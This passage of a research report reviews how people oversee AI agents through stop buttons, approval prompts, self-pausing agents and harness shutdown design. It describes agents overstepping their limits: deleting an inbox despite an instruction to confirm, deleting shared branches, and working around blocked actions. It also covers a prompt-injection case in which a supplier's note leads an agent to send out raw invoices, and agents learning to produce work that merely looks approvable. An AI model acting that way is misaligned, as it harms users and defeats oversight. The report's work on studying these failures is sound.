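| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting two correct answers. They caught no more errors than before. They seemed to find errors faster, though the confidence interval includes zero. Misplaced confidence rose, but its interval only just excludes zero.

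The new display probably made people more confident because it put green ticks beside requirements the agent had recorded as complete, even when the agent was wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

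These results probably overstate how well people would do with a stop button. Participants in the last two studies knew their job was to look for errors, and the agent had already finished. Someone supervising a live run has to find the same errors while the evidence keeps changing.

### Watching an agent on deceptive websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to live supervision. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

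The supervised runs were recordings. Participants could pause the video, let it play to approve what the agent was doing, or skip the rest if they disagreed. The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other.

Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. But their table shows that avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. For example, it rose from 33% to 80% for a harmful default setting but fell from 40% to 25% for a website that pushed people to register unnecessarily. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

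This comparison doesn't show how much the supervisors contributed, because a trap that the agent avoids by itself still counts as a success for its supervisor. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided the first 11 at least 91% of the time, but their success on the other five ranged from 25% to 82%. If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, people did worst on the decisions it left to them.

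Supervisors also avoided some traps without recognising them. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. People can prevent more harm by getting better at telling bad runs from good ones, or by needing less evidence before they stop a run. Tang's participants seem mostly to have needed less evidence. A dispatcher who worked this way would avoid some bad freight bookings but also cancel some good ones.

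People supervising an agent reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. Eight described switching between the two halves of the screen and often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

### When and why people stop checking

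People can look busy supervising an agent without checking anything that would reveal its mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in another two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

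Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each case:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Task contained a silent defect | 71 |
| Person did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Person checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
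| Check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 |
| Person fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed the other two defects by different routes.)

People most often missed defects because they did some checking but didn't check anything relevant. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

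Skill in Python mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. Averaged over all the tasks, people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

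Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users about why they stop checking its work. They mentioned time pressure, low stakes and a run of good results. One person checked the agent's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some knew they were being careless, while others realised it only after discovering a mistake, such as the AI citing an article that didn't exist.

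Professional developers described similar habits to Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them with at least seven years' programming experience. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They relied on substitutes for a full check:

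- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working in an unfamiliar area.

These habits are often sensible, since reading everything could take longer than doing the job by hand. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks, which finished before close monitoring seemed worthwhile. But the last habit is worrying because people check least when they are least able to spot a mistake by chance.

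When developers did notice trouble during a run, they usually relied on rough signs, such as the agent taking unusually long. Similarly, in Anthropic's own data, many interruptions happened because the agent was slow or stuck. A person can notice that an agent is stuck without understanding its work, but there is no such sign when an agent books the wrong truck quickly and smoothly.

### The irony of automation

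Engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. Someone who runs a chemical plant or flies an aircraft by hand keeps practising the skills needed in an emergency and knows what the system is doing. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves that person to watch for rare failures. They get less practice, pay less attention because nothing usually happens, and have to work out what is going on before they can help. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the better the machine handles ordinary work, the less prepared its operator is for the cases it can't handle.

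Later researchers called one part of this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only monitor a system lose track of its state, so when they have to take over, they must first work out what is happening. A user with a stop button could therefore press it too late, or press it in time but not know what to do next.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make the problem worse because they produce more material than a person can follow and take actions that nobody specified in advance. They also worry about a feedback loop. If tired users approve work that merely looks convincing, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve instead of correct work.

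The loss of attention has good support in the studies of agents. The loss of skill is less certain. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That doesn't show that a dispatcher who supervises a booking agent for a year will forget how to book freight. The difference between beginners and experts in *Looks Fine to Me* does suggest that such a loss would matter if it happened. (Passi co-wrote this paper, the interviews with developers and the Data & Society report, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be from three separate teams.)

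People can also improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the experiment, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. Some of the improvement probably came from practice with the tasks. In ordinary work, though, people may never learn which errors they missed, so they have less chance to improve.

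### Could better displays and alerts solve this?

One reply is that people miss errors because today's displays are bad, and better explanations, summaries and alerts will fix this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* takes a moderate version of this view, saying that clear displays, alerts, ways of ranking what matters and training can help people detect problems. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that no display can remove the fatigue of a long session or make up for a user who doesn't understand the work.

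The results partly support the reply. People readily spotted faulty code when they saw a check fail. The checklist did better than the flowchart in the second Magentic-UI study, although the tasks differed. But the most carefully designed display, in the third study, didn't help people catch any more errors, so a better display can make checking quicker without making it more effective.

Alerts are more promising for errors that software can recognise, such as a payment above a limit or a delivery date after Friday. The silent defects were silent because the automatic check didn't cover them, and an alert would also miss any error that its designer didn't anticipate and its software can't recognise. Someone who relies on alerts may also take their absence as evidence that all is well, as some participants did with passing tests.

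False alarms are the other difficulty. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 freight bookings are wrong, and an alert catches 90% of them but also goes off for 5% of the good bookings. A dispatcher would see 18 real alerts and 49 false ones per 1,000 bookings. Because nearly three in four alerts would be false, she might reasonably start ignoring all of them.

Some errors don't require stopping the agent, because it notices and corrects them itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) provides a dataset of 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent runs in web browsers and office software. The dataset records when each error began, whether the agent visibly recognised it and whether it recovered by itself. An alert for every error would interrupt many runs in which the agent was about to recover, so a good alert system would flag only the errors that the agent is unlikely to fix before they do harm.

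Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes to how people work, including regular breaks, rotating people between tasks and letting them review related actions in one batch. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor catches them. Planted errors would be especially useful because people's confidence is a poor guide to their performance. However, they warn that measuring supervisors' performance is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish people.

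### What a display must show for a stop button to be usable

Seeing more of what an agent is doing doesn't necessarily help people tell when to stop it. Passi and Singh describe a multi-agent system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Nobody could read that much during a run and still stop it in time. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few cues that reveal a serious problem, while they can still act.

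One example comes from a biology laboratory that tests agents on data about walking fruit flies. A fly's left and right legs should move alternately, so a researcher called Ryo plots the two movements as a red line and a blue line. If the lines don't alternate, he can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. He can do this because he knows how flies walk and because the plot shows the data instead of the agent's description of its work.

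Even a good cue won't reveal every error. Moving data between two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look normal. In another task, an agent used one fly to represent a whole group and happened to get a result close enough to pass. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer.

For the dispatcher, a usable display would first show which truck the agent is about to book, at what price and on what cancellation terms. It would have to show this early enough for her to react, not just as the booking goes through. She would also need to see the agent's assumptions and anything it looked for but couldn't find, such as whether the warehouse is open on Friday. Where possible, the booking details should come directly from the booking system, because a summary written by the agent can repeat the agent's mistakes.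 A short reason for the choice would save her from guessing why the agent made it, but a reasonable explanation shouldn't count as proof that the booking is right.

No experiment has tested whether such a display leads people to stop more bad runs in time. In the SAP experiment, the full activity display raised a screen's chance of being chosen by about 38 points, but participants didn't have to find any errors. People's impressions of what helps them are also unreliable. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants liked the original detailed display least on average but ranked it most helpful for checking answers, even though people in the first study had missed many errors with it. To find out which display makes a stop button useful, a company would have to plant errors in live runs and count how many people stop the run before the damage is done.

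## Do approval prompts and agents that pause themselves do the job better?

Approval prompts and agent-initiated pauses probably work better than a stop button for a small number of irreversible actions. Both can halt an agent when nobody is watching, which a stop button can't do. But people who see many prompts tend to approve the dangerous ones too, and agents often fail to ask when they should.

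### One deletion, three designs

Suppose the dispatcher asks her agent to clear old loading plans off a shared drive. The agent finds a folder called "Plans 2025" and prepares to delete it permanently. The folder also holds signed delivery notes that the accounts department needs.

If her only control is a stop button, the harness runs the deletion as soon as the model requests it. To stop it, she has to be looking at the screen, know about the delivery notes and press the button within a second or two. With an approval prompt, the harness holds the deletion until she answers. With an agent-initiated pause, the model has to recognise that "old" is vague and ask which plans she means.

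| | Stop button | Approval prompt | Agent-initiated pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she is on the phone | The folder disappears | The agent waits | The agent waits, but only if it thought to ask |
| What it relies on | Her watching | Her reading the prompt | The model recognising its own uncertainty |
| Main cost | Constant attention | Frequent interruptions | Needless or badly timed questions |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident at the company, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent picked out branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

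An agent can ignore an instruction to ask before acting, but it can't bypass an approval prompt if the harness blocks the tool call until the user approves it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

### Approval fatigue

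Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are for safe, routine commands that users should approve, so the figure alone doesn't prove fatigue. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, so part of that gap would remain even if they read every prompt.

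Changes over time are better evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and the rest became less likely. Those who approved more might have learned that the agents were good, but the study's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments pointed more towards habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may also reflect pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

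Fatigue also leads people to switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. The dispatcher has the same problem if her prompt shows the folder's name but not the delivery notes in it.

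### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

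Anthropic then ran the same commands past Auto mode's classifier. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937 (89%)** | **116** | **1,053** |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. Another 110 got past both.

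Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but it can't be the main reason they did so badly, since they missed about 83% at the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing of the dangerous commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

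The testers had nothing to lose because they were working in somebody else's practice environment, and many may have assumed that no command there could do real damage. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read the prompts more carefully, though the 97% approval rate suggests the difference may not be large.

The trial was also easier for the classifier than real use, because the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often ambiguous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions by Claude that went further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

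Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Auto mode on harder tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the limits on the agent were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, and 93% on clean-up tasks, the closest to the dispatcher's. One reason is that the classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project, so an agent that can't run a delete command may get much the same result by editing files. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier but hasn't published a score on this test.

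A classifier that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands Auto mode would have blocked in the testers' sessions. An earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the classifier wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless actions that reached it.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work for longer. In *Running auto mode in production*, it advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

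Yan's experiment provides some outside evidence on approval prompts. In it, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action refused 60% of those seven on average, but 12 people in this group allowed the deletion.

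Yan's participants probably did so much better than Anthropic's testers because seven of their 18 requests were bad, which gave them a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of commands. Dangerous requests are rare in real work, which is closer to Anthropic's trial in that respect.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to restore attention. Another group in Yan's experiment saw only ten requests because a model had approved the ones that looked harmless. The ten included all seven excessive actions, and people refused 54% of those actions, a slightly smaller share than in the group that saw all 18 requests. But the study took only about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about people who answer prompts all day.

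### Agents that pause themselves

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. They designed it for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily watch what an agent does on a screen. The researchers first had four people use an ordinary web agent for a week. In 95% of the cases where the agent made an unclear choice for them, they didn't realise there were other options, so they had no reason to press a stop button.

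Suppose someone asks Morae to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart. It decides whether to pause like this:

1. It takes any steps needed to reveal the options, such as searching and sorting by price.
2. The model generates questions about what might be unclear, such as whether several products fit the request or the user left something out. It answers them from the request, the page and its earlier actions.
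3. If nothing important is unclear, it continues.
4. If something is unclear, it checks whether it has enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. If not, it collects more.
5. Once it has enough, it pauses and offers the choice, for instance between three flavours at the same price.

Morae was only moderately good at pausing at the right time. In a test of 256 tasks, half needed a pause. Morae paused at the right step in 66% of these, compared with 51% for OpenAI's Operator. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early. Morae completed 45% of the tasks that needed no pause, while Operator completed 56%.

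Ten blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent Morae is based on. They used the agents on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor.

| Average | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time | 129 s | 87 s | 56 s |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
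| Confidence in using it alone (1–7) | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest, and rated their control over choices at 6.7 out of 7. But the agents differed in more than pausing. Morae played a sound for each action and confirmed results aloud, while Operator showed its work as streamed images that a screen reader can't read. An experiment that switched off only Morae's pauses would show how much of its advantage came from them.

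Participants recommended making the pauses adjustable. One was happy to let the agent carry on but thought others would want more frequent pauses. Another wanted the agent to show how confident it was, to help decide when to interrupt. Peng and colleagues suggest scoring how much each step needs a pause and setting a threshold for each user and situation, so a payment page would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling.

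Morae checks for unclear preferences, not danger. It might ask the dispatcher which plans count as old, but if the request had named the folder, it would find nothing unclear and would delete the delivery notes along with the plans.

### Asking at the right moment

Asking the user a question helps less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. When they removed the goal in one set of short tasks, at least one of three attempts succeeded 40% of the time if agents never received it, 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, and 44% if they received it halfway through. Information about which data to use stayed helpful for longer, until about the midpoint.

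When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked too late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question typically came 43–50% of the way through. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a control is unreliable when it depends on the agent to start it.

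One reason is that developers train models mainly to answer questions, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a training method with separate signals for when to ask and for whether the question recovers the missing fact. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

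Another approach is to predict when the user would step in. Guo and colleagues recorded people using a web agent and trained models on the recordings to make this prediction. Users rated an agent with these predictions 36.8% more useful than one without. But such a model learns from the moments when people intervened, so it may not learn to pause at errors people miss.

The harness can also schedule checks without relying on the agent's judgment. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates the schedule that should take the user the least time. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 77% after five steps and 60% after ten. Checking too often wastes time, but checking too late leaves the user more steps to search for the error and more work to redo. The method works backwards from the end of the task, weighing the time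 lost either way at each possible checkpoint.

In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut task completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it. In an earlier study with eight people, six said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. The method assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, but redoing a step can't restore a permanently deleted folder.

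### Approve every consequential action, or watch and step in?

The best argument for approval prompts is that the agent waits if the person does nothing. Requiring approval only for consequential actions should mean far fewer prompts than requiring it for every command.

People seem to want agents to ask first. A third group in Yan's experiment could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, including 29 of 35 for deletion. But when the agent asked about the timesheet, 17 of those 29 people let it go ahead. The group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% among people who were asked to approve every action, yet didn't feel reliably less in control. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. As with the stop button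 at SAP, people's requests for a control didn't reliably predict how they used it.

With monitoring, the user approves a plan at the start, lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. The argument for it is that constant prompts use up attention without adding much safety. A developer who isn't answering routine prompts may have more attention for the few steps that matter. Anthropic says that users most want to judge the overall strategy. Users reject 39% of plans, which fits that view.

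Anthropic's trial doesn't support this kind of monitoring, though. It compared prompts with a classifier, so it supports an automatic check. Nobody in the trial watched a run with a stop button available, and people who watch agents also miss many errors. But automatic checks can also leave users with too little control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research and open-source systems along with commercial agents. They criticise the commercial products for making users choose between constant requests and AI safeguards they can't always control.

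The choice should depend mainly on whether someone can undo the action. For editing a draft, monitoring is enough, since a missed mistake takes a few minutes to fix. For a permanent deletion or a non-refundable deposit, a prompt is safer than a stop button. The prompt should describe the effect, for instance "Permanently deletes 212 files, including 40 signed delivery notes", and appear rarely enough to stand out. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this makes sense only if they review more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

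### Harm that no prompt or question catches

An approval prompt covers one action, but the harm may come from several actions combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

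Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 33% when the prompt added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and 24% when a statement of the steps' combined effect replaced the log, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices. The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the statement did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

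A stop button lets the user halt the agent earlier, when it copies the invoices and before any prompt appears, but only if she notices the copying. Software that tracks where each file came from may be more dependable. When Hossain and colleagues let such a monitor block actions by itself, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 in 120 attacks to 6. But the monitor missed more when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete, which is likely in a company with many separate systems.

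Refusing a prompt may not end the danger either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when one is blocked. If the dispatcher refuses to let the agent delete the folder, it might move the files somewhere else or overwrite them one by one, and her approval rules may not cover those actions. Auto mode instructs Claude not to work around a block and hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, whereas a single stop ends the whole run.

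Some reasons to stop an agent come from outside its task. Suppose the agent is booking the truck to Lyon when the customer phones to cancel the order. The agent is still following its instructions correctly, so it has no reason to ask a question, and an approval prompt may not appear until it is ready to pay. Only the dispatcher knows the order was cancelled, so she needs a control she can use without waiting for the agent to ask.

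## What has to happen when someone presses stop?

When someone presses stop, the harness has to block the agent's next actions, deal with those already under way and report the current status to the user. Blocking new actions is fairly easy, but no harness can call back an action that another company's system has already carried out.

Suppose the customer in Lyon cancels the order, and the dispatcher presses stop just after the agent has booked a truck and sent the haulier a €300 deposit. A helper agent is about to email the warehouse a loading time. A complete stop would go like this:

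1. **The signal reaches the harness.** This is almost immediate if the harness runs on her own computer. If it runs on a server, the button has to send a message over the network. Closing the browser tab may send nothing at all, and then the agent carries on.
2. **The harness blocks new work.** It cuts off whatever the model is writing and discards any half-written tool call. It also has to check for a stop just before it runs each tool call. A harness that checks only between model replies could still run five bookings requested in a single reply.
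3. **The harness deals with calls under way.** It can end a program on its own machine, along with any other programs that one started. It can only ask an outside system to cancel.
4. **Helper agents halt.** Each helper runs its own loop, so the harness needs a list of every helper, background program and scheduled task that belongs to the run. Otherwise the warehouse gets its email after the main agent has stopped.
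5. **The harness withdraws access.** It revokes the agent's logins and its use of the company card, which limits what anything missed earlier can do.
6. **The harness saves the state.** This includes the conversation, the plan, every tool call with its result, and any calls whose result is still unknown.
7. **The user gets an account of what happened.** For example: "Truck booked. Deposit of €300 sent, not yet confirmed. Warehouse email not sent."

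That account should come from the harness's own log, because a summary written by the model could be wrong.

Someone has to check whether the deposit went through, and the harness can't if it has already revoked the only login to the payment system. One solution is to give the harness a separate login that the agent never uses.

### A payment that has already left

The deposit is the hardest part of this stop, because a payment company now has the request. What the harness can do depends on how far the payment has got:

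| Where the deposit is | What the harness can do | What the dispatcher should read |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the harness | Discard the request | "Deposit not paid" |
| Sent, with no reply yet | Ask the payment company for its status | "Deposit may have been paid, checking" |
| Reserved on the card but not collected | Ask the payment company to release it | "Deposit reserved, release requested" |
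| Collected | Request a refund | "Deposit paid, refund requested" |

A payment request that hasn't received a reply causes the most trouble. Closing the connection only stops the harness from receiving the reply, and the payment company may still process the request. If the harness records the payment as failed and the dispatcher later restarts the run, the agent could pay twice.

Many payment companies let the sender attach a unique code, known as an idempotency key, to a payment. If a second request arrives with the same code, the company returns the result of the first payment instead of charging the card again. The harness has to save the code before it sends the payment, or a badly timed stop could lose the code.

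Even a full refund doesn't undo everything. The money may take days to arrive, and the truck stays booked until someone cancels it separately. Depending on the haulier's terms, the dispatcher may owe more than the deposit.

### Kill, orderly stop and pause

Engineers who design factory machines distinguish three ways of stopping them. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, numbers them from 0 to 2, and each has a rough equivalent for agents:

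| Category | On a machine | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts at once | **Kill:** end the run and revoke access immediately, whatever the agent is doing |
| 1 | Halt under control, then cut the power | **Orderly stop:** start nothing new, finish or cancel the current step, save the state, then revoke access |
| 2 | Halt under control and keep the power on | **Pause:** halt, but keep the state and logins ready for the agent to continue |

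The comparison isn't exact, because an agent depends on two things that resemble power, the model's output and access to tools. A company can cut off either one and leave the other in place.

An emergency stop on a machine has to be category 0 or 1. The same rule makes sense for agents, since a paused agent still has its logins and a software fault could restart it. Pressing Esc in Claude Code stops the agent abruptly, like category 0, but leaves its access intact, like category 2. That suits a developer who wants to redirect the agent, but it would be a poor response to an agent following an attacker's instructions.

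For the dispatcher, an orderly stop is usually best, with a kill as the fallback if the agent hasn't halted within a few seconds. Server software often stops programs this way, by sending a shutdown signal, waiting for a set time and then forcing the program to end.

### Why an abrupt halt can do harm

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that abruptly stopping a process plant can cause the chemical release that operators want to prevent. Some chemical reactions give off heat, which pumps carry away with cooling water. If an operator cuts the power to the whole plant, the pumps stop but the reaction continues. Temperature and pressure then rise until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts. A safe shutdown follows a sequence. For example, operators can shut off the supply of chemicals while the cooling keeps running. An unnecessary emergency stop can also injure riders on an escalator.

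Agents can also do jobs that are dangerous to leave half finished. Suppose the dispatcher asks for a different haulier, and the agent cancels the old truck before booking the new one. A stop between the two steps leaves her with fourteen pallets and no truck. An agent that updates a company's website might switch off the security alerts, install the update and switch the alerts back on. If someone stops it while the alerts are off, the site stays unmonitored.

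A good stop therefore leaves things in a safe state, meaning that the halted system does no further harm and nothing is left dangerously half done. Developers can make this easier by reordering steps. For instance, the agent could book the new truck before cancelling the old one, though this risks a cancellation fee. Developers can also mark steps that belong together, so that an orderly stop takes effect before or after the whole group.

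Working out a shutdown sequence is harder for a general-purpose agent than for a chemical plant, whose designers know its process in advance. An agent often makes up its plan during the run, so the harness may be unable to detect that a cancelled truck needs a replacement. It could prompt the dispatcher to choose whether the agent should book the new truck before stopping. But she also needs a kill option that stops the agent immediately, without a prompt, in case it is doing harm at that moment.

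### Checkpoints, resuming and undo

To resume an agent after a pause, the harness needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. For example, developers using LangGraph, LangChain's open-source agent framework, build an agent as a set of connected steps, and LangGraph can save a checkpoint after each one. If the run halts, it can continue from the last checkpoint, even days later. Developers can also place a pause inside a step, where the agent waits for a person's answer.

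When a run resumes from a pause of this kind, LangGraph restarts the paused step from the beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. If one step paid the deposit and then asked the dispatcher to confirm a loading time, it would pay again after she answered. LangGraph's documentation advises developers to put such actions after the pause, move them to a separate step or make them safe to repeat. A saved idempotency key would make the payment safe to repeat.

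LangGraph also lets people return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. This restores the agent's record of the job but changes nothing outside that record. If the dispatcher goes back to a checkpoint from before the booking, the record will show no truck, even though the haulier still plans to collect the pallets. The agent may then book a second truck.

For actions on outside systems, the nearest thing to undo is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way of using them in 1987. They split a long database job into smaller transactions and paired each with another that compensates for it. If the job has to stop partway, the compensating transactions run in reverse order. For the freight booking, with the warehouse email already sent, the whole sequence would be:

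book truck → pay deposit → email warehouse → **send correction → request refund → cancel booking**

The order is reversed because later steps often depend on earlier ones. A refund request may need a live booking number, for example.

Compensating actions don't always work. The warehouse may already have turned away another delivery to make room, and the haulier may refuse the refund. The harness may also fail to send the request, so it has to keep retrying or pass the problem to a person. The harness needs access to the booking and payment systems throughout, which is another reason to revoke access last in an orderly stop.

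A user who presses stop may not want everything reversed. If the dispatcher only wanted a different loading time, automatically cancelling her truck would be a new mistake. A well-designed harness would list the actions it can still reverse, with the cost and any deadline for each, and let her choose.

### How well do agents take up changed instructions?

People often interrupt an agent to correct it, so the agent's ability to use the correction matters too. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 web tasks, which involved an online shop, a map, a forum, a coding site and a tool for managing a shop. They rewrote each task so the agent began with a flawed request. Later the user sent a message that put it right, normally 60% of the way through the agent's original run. There were three scenarios:

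- **Addition:** the user supplies a missing detail.
- **Revision:** the user corrects a mistake in the request.
- **Retraction:** the user withdraws a requirement.

The researchers compared these runs with runs in which the message never arrived, judging both by what the user finally wanted. The published counts imply these success rates for the three Claude models:

| Model | Addition: without message | Addition: with message | Revision: without message | Revision: with message |
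|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 4% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 5% | 37% |

The other three models, whose weights are public, succeeded in 22–30% of addition tasks when they received the message. The message made less difference in retraction tasks, because agents that never received it still succeeded fairly often. There, it mainly helped agents finish sooner.

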